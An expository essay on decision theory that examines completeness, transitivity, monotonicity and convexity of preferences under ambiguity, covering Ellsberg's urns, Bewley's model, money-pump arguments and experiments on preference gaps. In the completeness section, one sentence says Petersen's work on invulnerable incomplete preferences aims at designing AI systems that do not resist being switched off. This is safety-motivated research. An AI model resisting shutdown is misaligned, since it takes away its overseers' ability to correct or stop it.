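# Monotonicity, convexity, completeness and transitivity as conditions on preferences over acts without expected utility

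## Acts, preferences and the four conditions

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, among actions whose results depend on things outside their control. Under its standard account, subjective expected utility (SEU), a person attaches a probability to each way the world may turn out and a utility to each payoff, then takes the action with the highest average utility. Since the 1960s experimenters have found stable patterns of choice that do not fit SEU, and many theorists have given it up. They commonly keep four conditions on how a person ranks actions. Completeness means that the person can rank any two actions. Transitivity means that the rankings do not run in a circle. Strong monotonicity means that if one action pays more than another however the world turns out, it is better. Convexity means that an average of two actions is no worse than the worse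 of the two.

### From actions to acts

An everyday action must be simplified before it can be analyzed mathematically. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2014), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, illustrate this with an example from Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave SEU its classic foundation in 1954. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be good or rotten. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if it is good, and no omelet and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first yields a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. The cook can also throw the egg away.

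The states, "good" and "rotten", are the ways the world may turn out, which the cook cannot control. An act lists one consequence for each state and leaves out everything else about the action. Two actions with the same consequence in every state are therefore the same act, and the person has to be indifferent between them. Battigalli and colleagues call this assumption consequentialism and think it reasonable for someone who cares only about consequences and treats actions as means to them.

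When every consequence is a sum of money, an act is a list of numbers, one for each state. With two states, it is a pair. The following example adds numbers to an insurance problem from Whitmeyer (2025), *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*. Suppose a person has 10, in thousands of dollars, and may lose 8 of it. Insurance costs 0.25 per unit of cover. Without insurance, the person ends up with 2 after a loss and 10 otherwise, which is the act (2, 10), with the loss state first. Full cover costs 2 and gives (8, 8). Cover for half the loss costs 1 and pays out 4 after a loss, so it gives (5, 9).

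Each of these acts is a point in the plane, with the payoff after a loss on the horizontal axis and the payoff without one on the vertical axis. The points on the diagonal, like (8, 8), are the acts that pay the same either way.

Half cover is an equal mixture of no cover and full cover. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λa + (1 − λ)b is the act that pays, in each state, λ times what a pays plus (1 − λ) times what b pays. As λ increases from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line from b to a, which here contains every level of partial cover. A mixture differs from a coin toss between the two acts, because someone who tosses a coin between no cover and full cover may still end up with 2 after a loss, while someone with half cover never has less than 5.

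### Subjective expected utility

With two states, an SEU maximizer who gives the low state probability p values an act (x, y) at

U(x, y) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y),

where u is the utility of money. With more states the sum simply has more terms. Take u to be the square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, and let the person think a loss has a probability of 1 in 5. No insurance is then worth 0.2 × √2 + 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.813. Full cover is worth √8 ≈ 2.828, and half cover 0.2 × √5 + 0.8 × √9 ≈ 2.847, so this person buys half cover. A neighbour with the same utility function who puts the loss at 1 in 10 gets about 2.99 for no insurance, 2.92 for half cover and 2.83 for full cover, and buys none. The probabilities are "subjective" because they belong to the person, and two people may reasonably hold different ones.

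Savage derived the expected utility formula from postulates about preferences, which Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) set out in full in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. The first postulate requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Most of the difficulties have come from the postulates that ensure well-defined probabilities and let a person ignore the states in which two acts have the same outcome.

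### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described the trouble in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One of his examples has two urns with 100 balls each. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. The other also holds only black and red balls, but nobody tells the person how many of each. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour, and nothing otherwise, which makes four possible bets. (They are acts in the sense above. Each state is a pair of colours, one drawn from each urn, so there are four states.)

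People are typically indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the same urn. But they prefer a bet on either color from the known urn to a bet on the same color from the unknown urn.

No probability fits this. Let r be the person's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn and q the probability of drawing red from the known one. Under SEU, the preference about red means that

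q·u(100) + (1 − q)·u(0) > r·u(100) + (1 − r)·u(0),

which simplifies to q > r as long as $100 is better than nothing. The preference about black means, by the same steps, that 1 − q > 1 − r, or q < r. Both cannot hold. Changing the utility function does not help, because the argument uses nothing about utility except that more money is better. Nor does it help to suppose that the person distrusts the 50–50 urn, since q never had to equal one half.

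Ellsberg offered the urns as a thought experiment, but the pattern has held up well with real subjects. Machina and Siniscalchi report that the economist William Fellner found it among Yale undergraduates in 1961, and that later studies found the same overall pattern among business owners, actuaries and executives. Ambiguity aversion shrinks substantially, but does not disappear, when people price each bet separately instead of choosing between two bets side by side.

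Ellsberg thought it would be a mistake to dismiss this behaviour as error, because it is "deliberate and orderly" and follows a rule that one can write down. Suppose, for example, that the person thinks the unknown urn may hold anything from 40 to 60 red balls, and values each bet at its lowest average payoff in that range. A bet on either colour is then worth $40 from the unknown urn and $50 from the known urn, which produces the observed choices. This person holds several priors (probability distributions over the states) at once, and the literature calls the uncertainty about which of them applies ambiguity. Preferences that no single prior and utility function can represent by expected utility are non-expected-utility preferences. Hill (2019), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, credits Ellsberg's example with inspiring an "impressive range" of models of them.

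### The four conditions

Many of those models use different formulas but share much of the underlying preference ranking, in which a ≽ b means that the person finds act a at least as good as act b. Strict preference, a ≻ b, means that a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not. Indifference, a ∼ b, means that a ≽ b and b ≽ a both hold. Whitmeyer's statement of the conditions applies to acts with money payoffs and any number of states.

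Completeness requires that, for all acts a and b, a ≽ b or b ≽ a. In the two-state picture, the person can rank any two points in the plane, ties allowed. The condition covers a great many acts that nobody will ever face. Savage's cook has to rank even the strange act that produces a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten and ruins the other five when it is good. Battigalli and colleagues count ten billion acts in a problem with just ten states and ten consequences. A tie differs from having no ranking, because an indifferent person has compared the two acts and found them equally good.

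Transitivity requires that if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c. Moving repeatedly to an act the person finds at least as good therefore never leads to one worse than the first. Someone who strictly prefers half cover to none, full cover to half, and no cover to full violates the condition, because the first two preferences imply that full cover is at least as good as none. Together with completeness, transitivity divides the whole plane into classes of equally good acts, and these classes cannot cross. If two classes shared a point, every act in either would be exactly as good as that point, so all of them would belong to one class.

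Strong monotonicity requires that if a ≫ b, then a ≻ b, where ≫ denotes strict dominance: a pays more than b in every state. On the plane, every point strictly north-east of another is better than it, so (4, 6) beats (3, 5). The condition does not settle how (4, 6) compares with (4, 5), because the payoff is higher in only one state. A very cautious person who judges an act by its lowest payoff is indifferent between those two and still satisfies strong monotonicity. The term's meaning varies between papers. Echenique and Pourbabaee (2024), in *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, use "strongly monotonic" for a more demanding condition, which the cautious person violates: an act is strictly better if it pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one.

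Convexity requires that if a ≽ b, then λa + (1 − λ)b ≽ b for every λ between 0 and 1. If the person in the insurance example finds full cover at least as good as none, then every level of partial cover must also be at least as good as none. In the SEU calculation above, half cover was better than both full cover and no cover. Convexity allows this but does not require it, because the mixture only has to be at least as good as the worse of the two acts.

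Quah and Tang (2026) show in *Revealed Convex Preference* that complete and transitive preferences are convex if and only if, for every act c, the set of acts at least as good as c is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. To see why convex preferences imply this, take two acts a and b that are both at least as good as c. By completeness, one of them, say a, is at least as good as the other. By convexity, any mixture of the two is at least as good as b, and so by transitivity it is at least as good as c. For the converse, suppose a is at least as good as b and let c be b. The set then contains both a and b, and therefore their mixtures. The indifference curve through c can be pictured as the lower-left edge of the set, so under convexity it bows toward the origin or, in the limiting case, runs straight.

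Drawing indifference curves requires slightly more than the four conditions. Someone who ranks acts by the payoff in the low state, and looks at the high state only to break ties, satisfies all four but is never indifferent between two different acts, so there are no curves to draw. Echenique and Pourbabaee exclude such cases by assuming continuity, which requires that the acts at least as good as a given act, and the acts no better than it, each form a closed set (one that includes its own edge). Whitmeyer does not assume continuity. The curves are a good guide to the four conditions as long as one remembers that they rely on this extra assumption.

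### Where the package comes from

The same picture appears in economics courses with bread on one axis and wine on the other, where the same conditions describe a consumer choosing between baskets of goods. *Theory of Choice* (Wang, 2013), a set of lecture slides on consumer theory, glosses monotonicity as "More is always strictly preferred" and convexity as "Individuals prefer variety". In 1959, the economist Gérard Debreu extended this framework to uncertainty by treating a dollar in one state and a dollar in another as different goods. A taste for variety then becomes a taste for payoffs that do not depend too heavily on which state occurs.

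*Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) calls it "remarkable" that convexity, the condition consumer theorists use for baskets of goods, also characterizes risk aversion under SEU. Convexity over money payoffs therefore concerns risk as well as ambiguity. An SEU maximizer who enjoys gambling, and whose utility function curves upward, violates it even when there is no ambiguity.

In *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade*, Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008) used a general class of convex preferences to work out when people who perceive ambiguity can gain from trading before the state is known. In *Uncertainty averse preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011) studied "complete and transitive preferences that are convex and monotone" and proved a representation theorem that covers many of the formulas used in applied work.

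Their conditions nearly match the four above, but they average acts differently. According to *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015), they work in the Anscombe–Aumann setting, introduced in 1963, where an act pays a lottery ticket in each state instead of a fixed prize. Mixing two acts there means mixing the odds of the prizes state by state, which is closer to a coin toss than to half cover. They also assume continuity, and that the person obeys expected utility when comparing plain lotteries with known odds. The SEU maximizer who enjoys gambling therefore satisfies their version of convexity but fails the money version, so results from one setting do not automatically hold in the other.

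Whitmeyer calls preferences over money acts regular when they satisfy all four conditions, a formulation similar to that of Rigotti and colleagues. Whitmeyer asks how a person's choice responds when the payoffs of the available actions change, and seeks an answer that does not depend on the person's probabilities or utility function, or even on the person having any.

### Reasons for imposing a condition

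Theorists defend conditions like these on different grounds, and evidence that bears on one may be irrelevant to another. A condition may be a requirement of rationality, so that a person who violates it is making some kind of mistake. It may instead describe what people do, or simply make a problem solvable. *How Not to Do Decision Theory* points out that decision theory has never been an entirely unified field, and that some work in it starts from essentially normative questions about a rational decision maker. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?*, take the perspective of economists who only want to predict behaviour, and ask what such economists gain from axioms.

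Ellsberg wrote that, in his examples, many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend" to conform to Savage's postulates. That they do not tend to conform is a finding about behaviour, while their not wishing to, even on reflection, challenges the postulates as standards of rationality. Ellsberg's survey of his colleagues' reactions showed that a person can tend to violate the postulates and still wish to conform. By his account, which Machina and Siniscalchi quote, the economist Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, whereas Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, tended to violate them but felt guilty and went back to think further. Raiffa's first reaction counts against the postulates as a description of his behaviour but not as a standard, because he went on accepting them.

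Tractability probably explains much of convexity's popularity, though authors are less likely to dwell on it than on other grounds. Machina and Siniscalchi write that the interpretation of the Anscombe–Aumann version is "not entirely straightforward, or uncontroversial", and that this version became a reference point because it is familiar and "analytically convenient". Convexity is very convenient in market models. Quah and Tang note that it gives demand the mathematical form that proofs of equilibrium need, and Echenique and Pourbabaee rely on it in some of their results about sharing risk. Wanting to prove that a market has an equilibrium is a good reason for an economist to assume convexity, but it is no reason to think that rational people, or actual ones, value averages in this way.

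## Completeness: being able to rank any two acts

The usual defence of completeness is that people have to choose. Someone deciding about insurance ends up with or without a policy, and delaying the decision means going without. An observer who recorded the person's choice from every pair of acts would therefore have an entry for each pair. In *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues (2016) call this need to choose the "burden of choice" and accept that it makes any ranking inferred from choices complete by definition.

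Having to choose does not make that ranking transitive, however. In an example from the economist David Kreps, a consumer prefers 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine to 3 cans and 10 bottles, but cannot compare either bundle with 20 cans and 6 bottles. This consumer may sometimes take (3, 10) over (20, 6), and sometimes (20, 6) over (4, 11). Going by choices alone, (3, 10) is at least as good as (20, 6), which is at least as good as (4, 11), which is better than (3, 10). So the need to choose supports completeness only for a ranking inferred from choices, and that ranking may not be transitive. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) note in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* that economists often define rationality as completeness plus transitivity.

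The best-known case against completeness comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He granted that other axioms are also inaccurate about real life, but found this one "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Gustafsson, who defends completeness, retells one of Aumann's examples in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. The preference need not switch at an exact probability. There may be a range in between where the person has no preference either way, and it is hard to see what mistake the person is making.

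### Bewley's model

In 1986, Truman Bewley proposed what is now the standard model of incomplete preferences under uncertainty. The person has one utility function u but a set of priors. With two states, if q is the probability of the high state, the act (x, y) has expected utility (1 − q)u(x) + q·u(y). Then a ≽ b if and only if a's expected utility is at least as high as b's for every q in the set. If a has the higher expected utility under some priors and b under others, the person does not rank them. With a single prior, the model reduces to SEU.

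The other three conditions still hold. If a does at least as well as b under every prior, and b at least as well as c, then a does at least as well as c under every prior, so the ranking is transitive. If a pays more than b in every state, a has the higher expected utility under every prior, so the ranking is strongly monotone. The ranking is also convex if u is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. The expected utility of a mixture of a and b is then at least the weighted average of their expected utilities. If a ≽ b, that average is at least the expected utility of b under every prior, so the mixture is at least as good as b.

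Now let utility be linear and q lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Expected payoffs change at a constant rate with q, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

| Act | Expected payoff at q = 0.3 | Expected payoff at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 10) | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 11) | 4 | 7 |
| (2, 12) | 5 | 8 |
| (10, 0) | 7 | 4 |

The person cannot rank (0, 10) against (5, 5), because (0, 10) does worse at one end and better at the other. Adding 1 in each state gives (1, 11), which strictly dominates (0, 10), but the person still cannot rank it against (5, 5). The person finds the act at least as good as (5, 5) only when the addition reaches 2 in each state, which gives (2, 12).

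In practice, a gap differs from a tie in how the person responds to small changes. If the person were indifferent between (0, 10) and (5, 5), adding any bonus to one of them would make the person prefer it. Gustafsson uses the same test in reverse, making one option slightly worse, and a person with a gap between the two can still have no preference.

### Can someone exploit the gap?

Suppose the person holds (1, 11). A trader offers to swap it for (5, 5), and then to swap (5, 5) for (0, 10). The person does not rank the acts in either swap, so they have no objection to either. After both swaps, they hold an act that pays 1 less in every state than (1, 11), which they could have kept.

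The better-known money pump works on someone whose preferences run in a circle, and who therefore wants to make each trade. Here the person's preferences don't require them to make every trade. Gustafsson calls such a scheme "non-forcing" and concedes that it is an implausible way to make money, since the person may stop at (5, 5), in which case the trader has only exchanged one act for another. The argument must be that it is irrational even to be open to the loss.

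Gustafsson argues roughly as follows. Making both swaps is irrational. If the person's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the swaps must be irrational by itself, because otherwise the person does nothing wrong at any point. The second cannot be irrational, because (1, 11) is no longer available by then and letting it influence the choice between (5, 5) and (0, 10) would be like honouring a sunk cost. So the first must be irrational, and that cannot depend on what the person does afterwards. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the gap is reasonable, because the first swap exchanges two acts that the person does not rank.

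Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged the inference that if the sequence of swaps is irrational, one of the swaps must be too, and the numbers above fit his challenge well. At q = 0.35 the three acts (1, 11), (5, 5) and (0, 10) are worth 4.5, 5 and 3.5, so the first swap is an improvement. At q = 0.55 they are worth 6.5, 5 and 5.5, so the second swap is an improvement. Each swap is therefore justified by some prior the person takes seriously, though no single prior justifies both. Gustafsson replies that if only the sequence is irrational, the person has nothing at either moment to guide them away from it.

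A person could avoid the loss by swapping only for an act they strictly prefer to the one they hold, but this rule fails in a similar case. Suppose the person starts with (0, 10), and the trader offers (5, 5) for it and then (1, 11) for (5, 5). Someone who follows the rule refuses the first swap and keeps (0, 10), even though making both swaps would have given them (1, 11), which pays more in every state.

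A better rule is never to take an act that is worse than one already turned down. Someone who gave up (1, 11) for (5, 5) then refuses (0, 10), because it is worse than (1, 11). Petersen develops a more general version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, with the aim of designing AI systems that do not resist being switched off. The person compares whole plans at the outset, discards any plan whose result they rank below the result of another, and carries out one of those that remain. In the first case, this excludes only the plan that ends in (0, 10), and in the neighbouring case it excludes staying with (0, 10). Petersen argues that, however large the decision problem, someone who chooses in this way can never foresee that another sequence of choices would give them a result they prefer.

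Critics in the discussion of Petersen's work suspect that the plan implicitly brings completeness back. Once the plan is under way, the person acts like someone who ranks (5, 5) at or above (1, 11), and (1, 11) above (0, 10), which is a complete ranking. Petersen answers that no complete ranking predicts what the person does across different problems. Someone who takes (5, 5) today may take (1, 11) from the same menu tomorrow. Treating the two as tied doesn't explain the person's choices either. If offered (1, 11), (5, 5) and (6, 6), someone indifferent between the first two will certainly take (6, 6), but someone who can't rank them may still take (1, 11), because its expected payoff ranges from 4 to 7.

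I would put the remaining disagreement in one question: may a rational choice depend on acts that are no longer available?

 

On Petersen's rule, what a person may choose can depend on what they have already given up. Someone who simply faces a choice between (5, 5) and (0, 10) may take either, but someone who has just given up (1, 11) may not take (0, 10). Gustafsson regards that difference as irrational. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, rely on substantive assumptions that may be false. The assumption that the past is irrelevant is a good candidate, and someone who rejects it can leave some acts unranked without being money-pumped.

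### Completing an incomplete ranking

Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler (2010) accept both that people have gaps and that they must choose, and describe a person by two rankings. Cerreia-Vioglio (2011), in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, sets out their account. The "objective" ranking holds the comparisons that strike the person as uncontroversial, and it has Bewley's form. The "subjective" ranking holds the comparisons the person makes when forced to choose, and it is complete. Two conditions connect them:

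- Consistency: if a is objectively at least as good as b, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if a is not objectively at least as good as some sure payoff, then the sure payoff is subjectively at least as good as a.

Together these conditions fix the value of every act. For example, the expected payoff of (0, 10) is never below 3, so the act is objectively at least as good as any sure payoff up to 3, and by consistency the person chooses accordingly. For every sure payoff above 3, (0, 10) is not objectively at least as good, so by caution the person finds the sure payoff at least as good as the act. The act is therefore worth 3. In general, each act is worth its lowest expected utility over the set of priors. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. Under it, (5, 5) is worth 5, (1, 11) is worth 4 and (0, 10) is worth 3, so the person accepts the trader's first swap and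 refuses the second without needing to remember anything.

The 2010 account depends mainly on the assumption of caution, which a person with gaps in their ranking need not accept. Cerreia-Vioglio weakens this assumption so that the person can treat some priors as more plausible than others, which leads to a much larger family of cautious rankings. Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues instead let the person choose a over b whenever at least one prior favours a, which produces the beer-and-wine pattern. In their comparison, completing the ranking means giving up independence in the 2010 account and transitivity in their own.

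Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, start from a ranking that leaves fewer pairs of acts unranked than Bewley's rule does. In their model, a person prefers a to b when a has both the higher worst-case and the higher best-case expected utility. In the table, this puts (10, 0), which ranges from 4 to 7, above (0, 10), which ranges from 3 to 6, although Bewley's rule leaves them unranked. To complete the ranking, the person takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With weight α on the worst case, (0, 10) is worth 3α + 6(1 − α) = 6 − 3α, so two people who both began with (0, 10) and (5, 5) unranked can
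 end up choosing differently, with (0, 10) chosen if α is below one third and (5, 5) if it is above.

### When continuity forces completeness

A theorem that David Schmeidler published in 1971 shows that gaps can also clash with an assumption that looks purely technical. Suppose that preferences are transitive, that every act is at least as good as itself, and that the person strictly prefers some act to some other. Suppose also that two kinds of continuity hold for every act c:

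- The acts at least as good as c form a closed set, and so do the acts no better than c.
- The acts strictly better than c form an open set, and so do the acts strictly worse than c. (In an open set, a small enough change to any member never leads out of the set.)

If the set of all acts is connected, meaning in one piece like the plane, the preferences must be complete.

To prove this, take any a ≻ b and let S be the set of acts c for which c ≻ b or a ≻ c. S is open. It is also closed, because it equals the set of acts c for which c ≽ b or a ≽ c. If c ≽ b but not c ≻ b, then c ∼ b and so a ≻ c, and the other case is similar. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. S contains a, so it is the whole space, and every act is better than b or worse than a.

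Now suppose that the person cannot rank c and d. By the result just proved, c ≻ b or a ≻ c. Take c ≻ b, since the other case is a mirror image. Applying the result to c ≻ b gives d ≻ b or c ≻ d. The person cannot rank c and d, so d ≻ b. The set of acts strictly worse than both c and d is open and contains b. It is also the set of acts x with c ≽ x and d ≽ x, because if such an x were as good as c, then d ≽ c would follow. The set is therefore closed as well, so it must be the whole space. But then c is strictly worse than itself, which is impossible.

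The theorem doesn't force Bewley's rule, as stated above, to be complete, because the rule fails the second kind of continuity. The person strictly prefers (2, 12) to (5, 5), since it does as well at q = 0.3 and better everywhere else. If the 12 is lowered by a cent, it does worse at q = 0.3 and the preference disappears. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, finds the same tension for preferences over lotteries, and notes that Bewley's original version kept the open sets while later theorists mostly kept the closed ones. When preferences are complete, each kind of continuity implies the other, so there is no need to choose. The theorem is a poor argument that reason requires completeness, though, because it is hard to see why a reasonable person's strict preferences must all survive a small enough change when the person's standard is agreement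 among all priors.

### Gaps and games of chance

Lederman finds a conflict that does not involve continuity. A consumer likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer has no preference between keeping their present holdings, (0, 0), and gaining four apples while losing two oranges, (4, −2), or between keeping them and the reverse trade, (−2, 4). A coin toss between the two trades brings one apple and one orange on average, a clear gain that seems to be a reason to want the toss. But the consumer will end up with one trade or the other, and prefers neither to keeping their present holdings.

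Lederman turns the second thought into an axiom called Negative Dominance: if one lottery is strictly preferred to another, then some possible outcome of the first is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of the second. With complete preferences, hardly anyone would dispute it. With gaps, it conflicts with independence, as long as the consumer values gambles on a single fruit at their average:

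1. A coin toss between gaining and losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is the same toss with oranges. By independence, an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also as good as (0, 0).
2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each change adds fruit, so by independence the new lottery is better than (0, 0).
3. Regroup the four outcomes. An equal chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) involves only apples and is as good as (−2, 4). An equal chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
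4. By independence again, a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is better than (0, 0), which Negative Dominance forbids.

Bewley's model keeps independence and gives up Negative Dominance. In the example with priors from 0.3 to 0.6, the person ranks neither (0, 10) nor (10, 0) against a sure 4.5. A fair coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 5 under every prior, so the person prefers the toss to the sure 4.5. Lederman would rather keep Negative Dominance, and builds a consistent theory with a weaker form of independence. Neither choice is in itself a reason to reject gaps in the ranking, and people who have already given up independence because of Ellsberg's urns lose little by following Lederman.

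### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Gaps in a person's ranking are hard to observe, because someone who cannot rank two acts and someone who finds them equally good may both pick either one. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, addressed this problem with a series of closely related choices. Participants at Maastricht University chose 21 times between a known urn and an unknown urn, each holding 100 balls, each red or black. Drawing a ball of the participant's colour paid €15. The unknown urn stayed the same, while the number of winning balls in the known urn varied from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Participants could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device then chose for them. Someone who is indifferent at 45 winning balls should prefer the known urn at 50 and the unknown one at 40, and so should tick the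 box at most once, but someone who cannot rank the urns may tick it in several of the choices.

Of the 35 participants in the analysis, 48% ticked the box at least twice, 29% once and 23% never. The analysis excluded 20 others who made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list. In a second experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% of participants ticked the box at most once, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the repeated ticks in the first. In a third, the prize on the unknown urn rose to €20, and the ticks moved toward known urns with more winning balls, as expected if people hold a range of priors.

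The test's weak point is the random device, which some people may choose because they like having a coin decide, even if they can rank the two acts. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added a task to separate this explanation from gaps in preferences. Roughly half of the participants showed the pattern that suggests gaps. Of these, about half behaved as if they had gaps, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomize, and the rest fitted both explanations. A gap is therefore the better explanation for perhaps a quarter of all participants.

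Nielsen and Rigotti ran an experiment without the coin, asking 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. Each person compared each of two reference gambles with 25 others, and could answer that one was better, that the two ranked the same, or that they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers used the answers to train an algorithm that later picked a gamble for each person, and it ignored every "don't know". People therefore had a reason to report any preference they had, but not to invent one.

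Although 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, such answers made up only about 3% of comparisons. Participants who gave them did so only about 3 times in 50. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, the share of people who gave at least one rose to 76%. When the same people had to choose one option, violations of transitivity became far more common, and gaps and ties accounted for about a third of these violations. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95% of participants reported a strict preference in one part of the experiment and the opposite preference in the other. They treat these reversals as a sign of hidden gaps, and the reversals were most common on questions where other people answered "don't know". Simple error could also produce some of them, so 95% is better read as an upper limit on the share of participants with hidden gaps.

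The two teams disagree about where gaps come from. Bewley's model attributes them to beliefs, and Cettolin and Riedl's results fit that, since repeated ticks almost vanished once the unknown urn was removed. Nielsen and Rigotti found gaps among 36% of people who were certain of their probabilities and 43% of those who were not, and the share with gaps did not fall when they told people the odds. They conclude that the main source is unsettled taste for risk, which calls for a set of utility functions, as in Aumann's model, instead of a set of priors. The results may differ because of the tasks, since a sure €7.50 is easier to weigh against a gamble than a second gamble is.

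*Difficult Decisions*, an experiment with a different method, reports that when SEU cannot account for a person's choices, very general models that drop expected utility but keep completeness usually cannot either. If that holds more widely, some of the behaviour that theorists attribute to a complete ranking with an unusual formula comes from people who have no ranking of those acts.

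## Transitivity: ranking acts without cycles

A person who can rank any two acts may still be unable to settle on one out of three. Suppose that three states are equally likely and the person has these acts to choose from:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| b | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| c | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The person compares two acts state by state and gives large differences extra weight. A difference of d counts as d times its absolute value, so 20 more counts as 400 and 10 less as −100. Compared with b, act a pays 20 more in state 3 and 10 less in each of the other two states. The gain counts as 400 and the losses total −200, so the person prefers a to b. By the same arithmetic, the person prefers b to c and c to a.

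The menu {a, b, c} then has no best act, because whichever act the person picks, they would rather have one of the others. If preferences are complete and transitive, every finite menu has a best act. The person can find one by going down the list and switching whenever the next act is better than the one in hand. By transitivity, the act they end up with is at least as good as every other on the list. With the cycle, the result depends on the order of the list. For example, the order a, b, c leads to c, but b, c, a leads to a.

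The preference still satisfies the other three conditions:

- **Completeness.** Swapping two acts reverses the sign of every difference, and so of the total. At least one of the two totals is therefore zero or more.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If one act pays more than another in every state, every difference is positive, and so is the total.
- **Convexity.** In every state, the mixture λx + (1 − λ)y differs from y by λ times as much as x does. Every term in the total shrinks by the factor λ², so if x is at least as good as y, the mixture is too.

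Transitivity therefore does not follow from the other three conditions. Adding continuity would not make it follow, since the total changes continuously with the payoffs. The example needs a third state, because with two equally likely states the same rule favours the act with the higher average payoff, and a ranking by averages cannot cycle.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cycles are irrational is the money pump. Suppose the person above holds a, and a trader charges 2 for each swap.

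1. The trader offers c for a. After the fee, c pays 18 more than a in state 1 and 12 less in the other two states. That is 324 against 288, so the person accepts.
2. The trader offers b for c. The person has paid the first fee whatever they do now, so the comparison comes out the same way, and they accept.
3. The trader offers a for b, and the person accepts again.

The person now holds a and has paid 6, which leaves them with (−6, 4, 14) instead of (0, 10, 20), less in every state. The trader can then repeat the trades. Any fee up to about 2.4 would work.

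Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, finds it hard to imagine a sensible person who understands this game playing it. A person who knows that all three offers are coming can reason backward from the last one. If they hold b then, they will swap it for a. So if they accept b at the second offer, they will end up with a after paying three fees, which is worse than stopping at c. They therefore stop at c, having paid one fee for an act they prefer to a, and nobody has exploited them.

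Gustafsson describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead. The person again holds a, and the trader announces the whole schedule in advance:

1. The person can pay 2 to keep a and end the trading.
2. If they refuse, they can swap a for b at no charge, which also ends the trading.
3. If they refuse that too, they can swap a for c at no charge.

At the last offer the person would take c, because c beats a. The second offer is therefore a choice between b and c, and they would take b. So the first offer is a choice between b and a minus the fee of 2. Even after the fee, a yields 18 more than b in state 3 and 12 less in the other two states, so the person pays the fee. They could have kept a without paying by refusing all three offers.

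Earlier pumps of this kind were weaker because they assumed that people would go on trusting their own future rationality even after making an irrational choice, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Here the person's first choice ends the trading, so the argument doesn't need that assumption.

Gustafsson argues that the person will pay if the fee is small enough, because anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin. A person who minds being exploited might still refuse, because they regard "a less 2, when I could have had a for free" as worse than plain "a less 2". Gustafsson thinks this preference is irrational, because the person already predicts that they will not end up with a for free and so should treat that chance as a sunk cost.

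Another reply is to choose by plan, resolving from the start to refuse every offer and keep a. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), accepts that nobody can exploit a person who does this, but argues that rationality does not require it, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of the reply and rejects them all. The difficulty arises when the trader offers c. If the person still prefers c to a but refuses it, they act against their preference. If making the plan has changed what they prefer, they have escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the money-pump argument recommends. And it is hard to believe that the plan makes them unable to accept c, since people do break their plans.

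Someone whose only problem is gaps in their ranking can avoid the money pump by planning, without ever turning down an act that they strictly prefer, while someone with a cycle has to turn one down. This makes the money pump a stronger argument for avoiding cycles than for completeness, although it still assumes that a rational person judges each choice by the acts that remain available. The argument also doesn't show how often anyone loses money in this way, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that such situations are likely.

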